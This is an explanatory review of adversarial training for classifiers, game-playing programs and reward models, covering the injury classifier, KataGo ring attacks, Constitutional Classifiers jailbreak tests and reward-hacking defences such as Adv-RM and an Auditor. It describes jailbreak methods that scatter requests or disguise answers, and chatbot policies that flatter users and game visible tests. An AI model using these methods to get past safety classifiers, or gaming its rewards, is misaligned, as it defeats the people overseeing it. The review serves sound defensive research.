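In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A security problem has the same structure when a defender can guard against attack A or attack B but not both, and the attacker succeeds by using the unguarded one.

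Whichever side commits first always loses, because the other side can respond to its choice. The attacker uses attack B if the defender is visibly guarding against attack A, but the defender guards against B if the attacker has to commit to it first. When the two sides take turns giving their best response to each other's last move, they cycle. The defender guards against A, the attacker switches to B, the defender guards against B, the attacker returns to A, and the defender guards against A again.

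The defender can do better by tossing a coin for each input to decide whether to guard against attack A or B. An attacker who can't see the toss then succeeds half the time with either attack. Any other split is less safe. If the defender guards against A 70% of the time, for example, the attacker can use B and succeed 70% of the time. But even the coin toss protects poorly against an attacker with many tries, who has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

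A developer who releases a model with fixed weights moves first, and attackers can then choose an attack that works against it. If the developer retrains the model only on the latest attack, an older attack may work again, and the two sides can keep repeating the same moves. This cycle doesn't occur if one model can withstand both attacks at once, because it then no longer matters who moves first. Much therefore depends on whether defending against a new attack weakens the defence against old ones.

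### When alternating training converges

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved that adversarial training can cycle even for a linear classifier. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.01 for examples labelled +1 and −0.01 for those labelled −1, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.02. The rounds go as follows for the +1 examples.

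- The classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
- The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02, so its average becomes −0.01.
- The retrained classifier gives it a negative weight.
- The attacker raises it by 0.02 instead, so its average becomes 0.03.
- The next classifier gives it a positive weight again.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both classes, and the classifier gives it no weight. A larger shift would gain the attacker nothing, because the classifier ignores the feature. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of their game gives zero weight to all features the attacker can cancel out this way. Always training on the strongest attack can therefore miss the robust solution.

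They tested this on a version of the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they wrote the worst-case loss as a formula in the weights and minimised it directly, clean and robust accuracy were both 70%. Such a formula exists for linear models but not for large neural networks.

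Robustness also depends on how far the classifier moves between attacks. On a test with handwritten zeros and ones, alternating training with one weight update per attack was about as robust as direct minimisation. A second update per attack cut its robust accuracy by about 10%, and a third by almost 20%. The standard PGD loop makes only one update per attack, so it is less exposed to this problem than full retraining on each new batch of attacks.

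Alternating training can converge only if there is a model at which neither the attacker nor the defender would gain by changing strategy. The defender must also respond to earlier attacks, not just the latest one. In a method called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players use this method in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the frequencies of heads and tails each approach one half for both players.

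The practical equivalent is to keep attacks from every earlier round in the training data. This doesn't guarantee that the latest model is safe. Balcan and colleagues cite work in which average results converge while the individual moves keep cycling. Training can also appear to have converged when the attacker's search is only stuck.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether repeated attacks could make failures extremely rare. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier blocked continuations in which a character was injured. They trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples before three rounds of attack.

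- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those examples to produce 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904.

During these rounds, a passage counted as a successful attack if the classifier put the chance of an injury below 5%. The finished filter was stricter and blocked anything above about 0.18%. To choose this threshold, the researchers asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, then picked the lowest threshold that hardly affected their preferences. At that level the classifier blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but this did little damage because the language model could write another.

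With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The last classifier resisted the attacks on earlier versions, and attacks on it also fooled most of the earlier versions. The rounds had therefore removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. On ordinary text, however, the miss rate stayed the same, at 2 of 2,447 injuries for both the first and last classifiers.

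Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the team's first blog post had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, a colleague had used the tool to write a passage that described an explicit, fatal injury, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

The classifier had also barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted attacks as harmless, so any improvement at the strict threshold came mostly from raising scores that were still very low. The reassessment suggests that the classifier may have learned to recognise the contractors' style instead of getting better at identifying injuries.

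The paper also criticizes the design of the rounds. Contractors mostly submitted borderline injuries, so the training set contained few blatant ones. They also reused simple tactics that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to look for other weaknesses. The classifier was also small, with 304 million weights, and some failures probably reflected poor reading comprehension, which more adversarial training might not fix.

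### Go programs that lose to weak players

A Go program typically contains a neural network that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. A search looks several moves ahead and favours moves that lead to high estimates. The network is therefore an evaluator, and an opponent can beat the program by steering it into positions the network misjudges.

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. Its strategy depended on KataGo misjudging the safety of large groups of stones arranged in a ring.

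Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was one that KataGo's developer had introduced in December 2022, which started a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of the kind the adversary had exploited. The original adversary won no games against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that program and raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defended program's training.

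The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

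In the table, "search" is the number of look-ahead steps the defended program took before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 steps.

| Defended program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
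| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo, with a modest amount of search, usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, partly because games from every round stayed in its training data. It lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had already faced. But the newly trained adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, beat the final program in most games at low search, using less than 5% as much training computation. More search made the program much harder to beat, but the ninth-round adversary could still beat it.

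Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between them and find them about equally easy to answer, yet KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next. The vision transformer also lost, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges.

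### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers that guard a chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. One checks the user's prompt, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway through. The classifiers are designed to block universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

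The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each kind. Other programs then translate them, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data without waiting for people to collect examples.

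In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking a prototype. None found a single strategy that got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

But the participants had found another weak evaluator, an automatic grader that scored their answers against lists of expected facts. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited this grader. Some got points for length alone, and others reworded the questions to sound innocent and drew out general technical knowledge. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the test's focus on universal jailbreaks because a strategy that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports got answers to more than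 six questions at the half-detail standard.

An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the chatbot's running costs. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a guarded chatbot to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's online account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas on a real service it could update them as attacks came in.

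#### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) identified two general weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the chatbot answer in a disguised form that made sense only when read with the prompt. Such attacks also made the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The wide gap between the two suggests that attackers might find others that reduce accuracy less.

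In the redesign, a single classifier, called an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt. This needed no new kind of training, because the existing prompt classifier could already do it. To save computation, a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores from both stages, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

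The table counts serious failures, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Computation is measured relative to the earlier design, so the final 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' computation, not the chatbot's.

| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
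| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new designs clearly use less computation, but the evidence that they are more robust is weaker. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three new designs together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement over the old design but doesn't show which new design is best. The questions and the prize money also changed between tests.

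Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but experts outside the prize programme found them for the two-stage version, with great effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that drop didn't come from the redesign, since their own copy of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

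### Which lessons carry over

In all three cases, defending against known attacks was much easier than preventing new ones. The injury classifier and KataGo also kept most of their resistance to old attacks. So retraining need not go in cycles, as matching pennies does, if old attacks stay in the training data. The attacker still has the advantage of moving second, and a developer can measure that advantage only by searching for attacks again after the last round of training.

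The variety of attacks in each round seems to matter more than the number of rounds. When contractors repeated a few tactics, the retrained model still missed blatant injuries, and nine rounds of adversarial training in Go covered only part of a single family of attacks. Synthetic data can cover a wider range of attacks, but Anthropic's participants still found gaps.

Other results depended on the setting. Blocking a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable only because the story generator could try again. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the labels are not in dispute, and playing well does not inherently conflict with playing robustly. The program can also search more when the stakes are high. Anthropic benefited from jailbreaks that made its chatbot less capable, and much of its progress came from showing the classifier more context instead of training it on more attacks.

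### How model size changes the balance of costs

Attack and defence both improve with more computation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how fast each improves, using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the models classified text, for example as spam, or chose the more helpful or less harmful of two conversations.

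In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Without adversarial training, some larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones.

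Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation and the model's size stays fixed. For instance, if the computation the attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

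With the same amount of compute used for adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This favours building an evaluator from a larger model over running more rounds on a small one, as long as the developer can afford to run the larger model.

The Go results show that comparing total computation can be misleading. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The attacker still won because it needed to find only one new weakness, while the defender had to cover them all.

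Howe and colleagues found a similar limit. They trained models on attacks that added text to the end of an input, then tested them with the added text placed earlier. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the text came slightly before the end, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. The defender also gained less from extra computation when attacks were unfamiliar. Howe and colleagues used GCG attacks for training. They suggest that training on attacks on embeddings or hidden layers, which take less computation, might improve the defender's gain, but they did not test this.

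## Training reward models against the policies that exploit them

Developers train a reward model r on pairs of responses that people have compared. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. With scores of 2.1 and 0.4, as in the earlier threat model, the loss is 0.17. The loss is computed only on the responses in the data, so it doesn't limit the score of a bad response that no annotator has seen.

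Worst-case training adds a search to the loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − max over allowed edits of r(edited rejected response))

If the search raises the rejected response's score from 0.4 to 2.3, the loss rises to 0.80, and the gradient that pushes the two scores apart becomes 3.6 times as large. A developer can also add a separate penalty for edits that raise a score, or run the search in advance and add the bad responses it finds to the training data.

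### Penalising edits that raise a score

Tamber and colleagues use a penalty called a squared hinge:

w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

For every response in a batch, the program makes one change, such as a character edit, a token swap guided by gradients, or the insertion of an unrelated sentence. If the change raises the score, the program adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the rise. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. The weight w scales the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

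The hinge penalty applies even when an edit doesn't change the ranking. If the chosen response scores 5 and an edit raises the rejected response's score from −1 to 0.5, the pairwise loss rises only from 0.002 to 0.011, but the hinge penalty is 2.25w. The larger penalty is appropriate because the edit raises a policy's reward whether or not the ranking changes.

The one-step embedding attack starts from a random point in a small ℓ2 ball around each token's embedding, and the model trains on the sum of the ordinary and perturbed losses. Another method trains the model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The combined recipe perturbs every embedding and applies one randomly chosen edit to each response, which takes less computation than applying every edit. It leaves out paraphrasing, which had helped little.

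The reward models had 3 billion weights each, and the attacks targeted 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts. Before the attack, every model had ranked these responses below the chosen ones. In a separate test, unrelated sentences were inserted into the 100 chosen responses, 20,000 times in all, and any rise in score counted as a success. Context-based swaps use a second language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. The table gives attack success rates, with average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks in the last column.

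| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Context-based swaps | Inserted sentences | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
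| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The combined recipe also raised the mean number of gradient-guided edits per attack from 94 to 272. That average counts each failed attack as 512 edits, the most the search allowed. Among successful attacks alone, the mean roughly doubled, from about 73 to about 141.

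A heavier penalty gave more protection. When Tamber and colleagues trained on gradient-guided swaps at their highest penalty setting, those swaps succeeded 42.0% of the time and character edits 30.3%, but context-based swaps still succeeded 89.7%. Ordinary accuracy was 62.8%.

In a test on a search engine's ranking model, training on character edits looked very effective when the attack had a small search budget, cutting the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. With the full budget, the training cut the success rate only from nearly 100% to 78%.

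### Why protection carries over poorly

Gradient-guided swaps usually turn part of a response into gibberish, and a model can learn to stop rewarding gibberish without learning anything about fluent sentences on the wrong subject. Training on embedding perturbations shows this most clearly. With ordinary training, inserted sentences succeeded 2.33% of the time. With embedding perturbations, they succeeded slightly less often at the middle setting, but about 4% of the time at the weaker and stronger settings. Training on inserted sentences carried over somewhat better to gradient-guided swaps, raising the mean number of edits from 94 to 142.

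Context-based swaps are harder to defend against partly because they can change what a response means. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the search rewrote the second half of a harmful answer until it contained garbled warnings that such material was dangerous and illegal. That text may deserve a somewhat higher score, but it should still have scored below a refusal because the harmful first half was unchanged. The 97% success rate therefore probably includes some cases where the reward model made no error.

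Larger models were not consistently more robust in these tests. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of a strong public reward model that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against 86% of responses for the model with 1 billion weights, 68% for the one with 3 billion and 88% for the one with 8 billion.

The combined recipe lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points for the 3-billion-weight model and raised it from 66.9% to 67.8% for the 8-billion-weight model. Robust image classifiers usually lose far more accuracy. One reason for the difference is that an unrelated sentence doesn't improve a response, so a model can learn to ignore it without discarding useful information. Tamber and colleagues also chose the strength of each method by its loss on unaltered held-out pairs, which ruled out in advance the settings most harmful to ordinary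 performance.

### The test in reinforcement learning

A reward model that resists edits would be of little use to a developer if policies could still exploit it in other ways, so Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots against the ordinary and hardened reward models. As is usual, they penalised each policy for drifting from its starting model, measuring drift by how far its next-token probabilities had moved.

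Policies trained against the hardened reward models drifted less, and those trained against the most strongly hardened one drifted least. An LLM judge compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts on a scale from −2 to 2. It preferred the policies trained against hardened models by an average of 0.07 with a weak drift penalty and 0.10 with a stronger one. With the stronger penalty, the policy trained against the medium-strength model won 46.1% of comparisons, lost 39.9% and tied 14.0%.

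These differences are small but statistically significant, though the significance test accounts for variation between prompts and not between training runs. No humans rated the answers. Less drift is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since a policy can also drift because it is improving.

The most strongly hardened reward model had a slightly higher loss on unaltered pairs than the ordinary one, but the policies trained against it were better. This suggests that ordinary accuracy tests miss something that affects policy quality, since a developer who chose between the two by held-out loss would have picked the ordinary model.

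### Training a policy to find bad responses

A policy can write new responses as well as edit existing ones, so in their method, Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train a second policy solely to find responses that the reward model overrates.

1. Take the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂. These can be two models trained on the same data in a different order. Rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
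2. For each prompt, set a threshold equal to the average R₁ score of ordinary responses.
3. Train the attacking policy by reinforcement learning. A response above the threshold earns R₁ − λR₂, with λ around 10. A response below it earns much less.
4. Keep the responses that exceed the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, by more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
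5. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt that R₁ rates above average. Label the ordinary response "chosen" and the found one "rejected".
6. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch with the usual pairwise loss, and attack again.

With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from R₁ and −2 from R₂ receives a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. One that scores 2 and 1.5 receives 2 − 15 = −13, even though R₁ scores it higher. The large λ matters because two models can give a response different scores that are both high. In a test where a third, larger reward model replaced human judgement, 93% of the attacks produced responses that it scored far below ordinary ones. This fell to 16% with equal weights for R₁ and R₂, and to zero without the threshold.

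In the same test, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). Among the attacking policy's responses, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. A developer can therefore use disagreement to identify extreme failures, but not to rank normal answers.

Adv-RM also worked against large public reward models. Human annotators agreed that the response it found was worse in 100% of sampled pairs for a model with 27 billion weights, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. Each model had its own weakness; the smallest, for example, gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another, so a developer can't rely on a list of bad responses found by attacking other models.

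After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. In reinforcement learning on real preference data, policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a simulated version of the test, their best performance was only slightly higher, so retraining mainly delayed the point at which policy training went wrong. The whole process took 672 chip-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary reward model training.

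This attacker found no more successful attacks after two rounds, but a different attacker still might. In Go, nine rounds of hardening did not stop a newly trained adversary. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs also made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this happened because the responses the attacker found were too similar to one another.

### Using the reward model to guide the search

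*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a search to build a response one token at a time, rather than training an attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, the search takes a language model's five most likely next tokens and picks one based on the reward model's score for the text so far and a fluency term.

To find good responses that the reward model scores too low, the search starts from a model trained on the preference data and picks tokens that lower the score. To find bad responses that score too high, it starts from a model trained on the same data with every label reversed and picks tokens that raise the score. The starting model is meant to make the response good or bad, while the choice of tokens steers the search towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

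Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search only to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what the model learns. They keep the variants that reverse the ranking. Adding up to two variants per selected pair enlarges the training set by about 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs on one dataset.

They then tested the retrained model on responses with added padding, odd capitals, repeated phrases or misspellings. It was more robust on average, though slightly less so against odd capitals. The 2026 conference version reports an average improvement of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these drops could be due to chance.

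Results depend heavily on how the discovered failures are used in training. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the old reward model on those failures alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. They got good results only by mixing the failures with all the original pairs and retraining from scratch.

Adv-RM can find kinds of bad responses unlike anything the original chatbot would write. REFORM stays closer to fluent, likely text, and it also corrects scores that are too low, which Adv-RM does not search for. These low scores matter because a policy learns to avoid good responses that score badly.

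### Detecting exploits without changing the scores

Adversarial training can also produce a detector that works alongside an unchanged reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two opponents. The Hacker is a policy that earns reward for high scores and for avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's final internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

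The program updates the Auditor only when the Hacker is fooling it, so that neither becomes much stronger than the other. It also stores exploits the Auditor missed and mixes them into later training. Like fictitious play, this is meant to stop the Auditor from forgetting old attacks.

A new policy then trains on the reward

r × A^γ

where γ sets how severely suspicion reduces the reward. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The multiplication makes sense only for positive scores. A negative score moves up towards zero when multiplied by a small number, so suspicion would then raise the reward.

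Beigi and colleagues compared the method with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. The table gives results for a chatbot with 8 billion weights. Sycophancy is how often the chatbot gave in to a user who disagreed with a correct answer, and gaming is how often it exploited visible tests instead of solving a programming task.

| Defence during reinforcement learning | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Programs that worked |
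|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM probably did worse here because its two reward models were trained on similar data and were both biased toward agreeable answers. The search relies on disagreement between the models, so it misses mistakes they share.

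The retrained reward model did worse than the Auditor, even though it was retrained on the Hacker's responses. This may be because the activations contain information that is missing from the single score. Among responses with equally high scores, the genuine ones and the exploits differed clearly in their activations. Beigi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can get around, while the Auditor checks every response during training. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, and a retrained reward model scores every response too.

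The Auditor was less reliable on kinds of exploit outside its training. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or padded answers detected the other fairly well, but transfer to or from gaming was only a little better than chance.

### Editing the scoring head

In their last step, most reward models score a response with a weighted sum, w·h, where h is the list of final activations and w is a list of weights called the reward head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward head, without further training.

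HARVE starts from pairs of a good response and a flawed version of it, and keeps those where the reward model scores the flawed version higher. For each kind of flaw, it averages the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction v. It then removes the part of w that lies along these directions.

Suppose the reward head has weights w = (2, 1) and there is one flaw direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along v raises the score by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of w along v is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), so moving along v no longer changes the score. But if raising the first activation by 1 reflected a real improvement, the edit also cuts the reward for that improvement from 2 points to 0.8.

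For all eight reward models they tested, Liu and colleagues subtracted 1.1 to 2.5 times the component along the flaw directions. Because this removes more than the whole component, the edited models lower the score for movement in those directions instead of ignoring it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 13 kinds of flaw. Eight concerned law, policy and compliance, such as invented legal authority and missing caveats, and the team edited each model to correct the three or four of these that it handled worst. On those, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by an average of 21.1 points, and was 13.7 points higher than after the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the other flaws, the share rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. Results on a separate public benchmark mostly improved too, but the team had used it to choose the strength of the edit, so it isn't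 an independent check.

HARVE is quick enough to repeat whenever someone finds a new flaw, but it needs access to the model's weights and a set of matched examples. Nobody has yet shown that it helps in reinforcement learning. Training would push the policy toward outputs that the edited model still overrates, and the edit removes only the directions that someone has already found.

### Who decides that a found response is bad?

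A photograph altered by an adversarial attack keeps its original label, but a search for text that a reward model overrates returns a response that no annotator has compared with any other. The response's high score could be a mistake, or the response could be good.

| Method | Why a found response counts as bad | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | It is an edited copy that outscores its original | None for individual edits |
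| Adv-RM | A second reward model scores it much lower | People and LLM judges compared samples |
| REFORM | A model trained on reversed preferences wrote it | Two language models rated samples |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Its score is high and its activations are unusual | A comparison with labels checked by task measures |
| HARVE | A language model inserted a chosen flaw | Law students reviewed all 784 pairs on law and compliance |

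When one reward model (R₁) gives an unusual answer a high score and a second (R₂) gives it a low one, Adv-RM uses the answer as a rejected example. If R₁ was right, the new reward model learns R₂'s mistake. For the 70-billion-parameter model, people agreed that the response Adv-RM found was worse in 83% of sampled pairs. At that rate, about 170 of 1,000 new training pairs would have the wrong label or no clear winner.

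Replacing people with an LLM judge can make this check much less reliable. For attacks on the same 70-billion-parameter model, one judge agreed that the response the attack found was worse in 71% of cases, but another agreed in only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues counted a judge's verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses, which explains part of the shortfall. They also suspect that the attacks fooled the judges.

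REFORM's labels depend on the original data. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a user asks how to steal personal data, and both the chosen and the rejected response in the dataset comply. The search found a misspelled answer that also complies and scores 6.03, while the chosen response scores 3.38. Lowering the misspelled answer's score is sensible, but the resulting pair still teaches the model to prefer one harmful answer over another.

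### What a wrong label does

Wrong labels on found responses do more damage than wrong labels on ordinary pairs. The pairwise loss adjusts the scores of each pair with a weight of σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)). An ordinary pair with a chosen response scoring 2.1 and a rejected response scoring 0.4 has a weight of 0.15. If a found response scoring 2 is rejected in favor of an ordinary response scoring 1, the weight is 0.73, nearly five times as much. The search picks responses because they score highly, so when it returns a good response by mistake, training wrongly lowers that response's score with a large weight.

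The share of wrong labels can also grow as the reward model improves. Suppose a first search returns 900 bad responses and 100 good ones that the labelling method mislabels as bad. Retraining fixes most of the real errors, and a second search returns 50 bad responses and 100 good ones that are again mislabelled. The share of wrong labels has risen from 10% to two thirds, although the labelling method is no worse. A developer who keeps retraining until the search finds nothing may spend the last rounds training the reward model to give good responses low scores.

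Beigi and colleagues measured how much the labelling of exploits matters for their Auditor. Without a filter, they treated every response from the Hacker as an exploit. Their filter picks responses that outscore the preferred answer and move the activations in a different direction from the one that separates preferred from rejected answers. With the filter, gaming fell from 27.9% to 18.4% and sycophancy from 40.3% to 36.4%. Labels checked against task measures gave similar rates of 19.8% and 37.2%.

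Beigi and colleagues note that the filter may miss failures that the reward model can't distinguish from real quality, or that come from faults in the preference data. For example, if annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones, the direction that separates preferred from rejected answers will also favor confidence over correctness.

Writing labels as rules also makes them easier to check. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model regularly reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores, describes any new exploit in words, and adds a penalty for it to later rewards. A person can review a short list of such rules far more easily than a thousand labelled pairs. But the language model may misclassify a good habit as an exploit, and a wrong rule penalizes every response it matches.

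In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained only on its own signals often fails, and that human preference data is still needed. They also warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on reward hacking that is harder to detect.

Reviewers can check a random sample of the found responses instead of reading all of them. If they read 100 out of 1,000 and find 5 wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the whole batch is probably between 2% and 11%. That estimate is often enough for the developer to decide whether to use the batch, and repeating the check in every round would show whether the share is growing. Reviewers should be able to mark a pair as a tie so that the developer can leave it out.

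Developers can label some responses reliably because they know how the responses were produced. A response written for a different prompt is almost always worse than one written for the prompt in question, so a developer can add such pairs without asking anyone to judge them. Bukharin and colleagues found this a strong alternative to Adv-RM, but reinforcement learning stayed stable for longer with Adv-RM. The errors that a policy exploits are often less obvious than an answer to the wrong question, which makes them harder to label correctly.

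## Hardening LLM judges and answer verifiers

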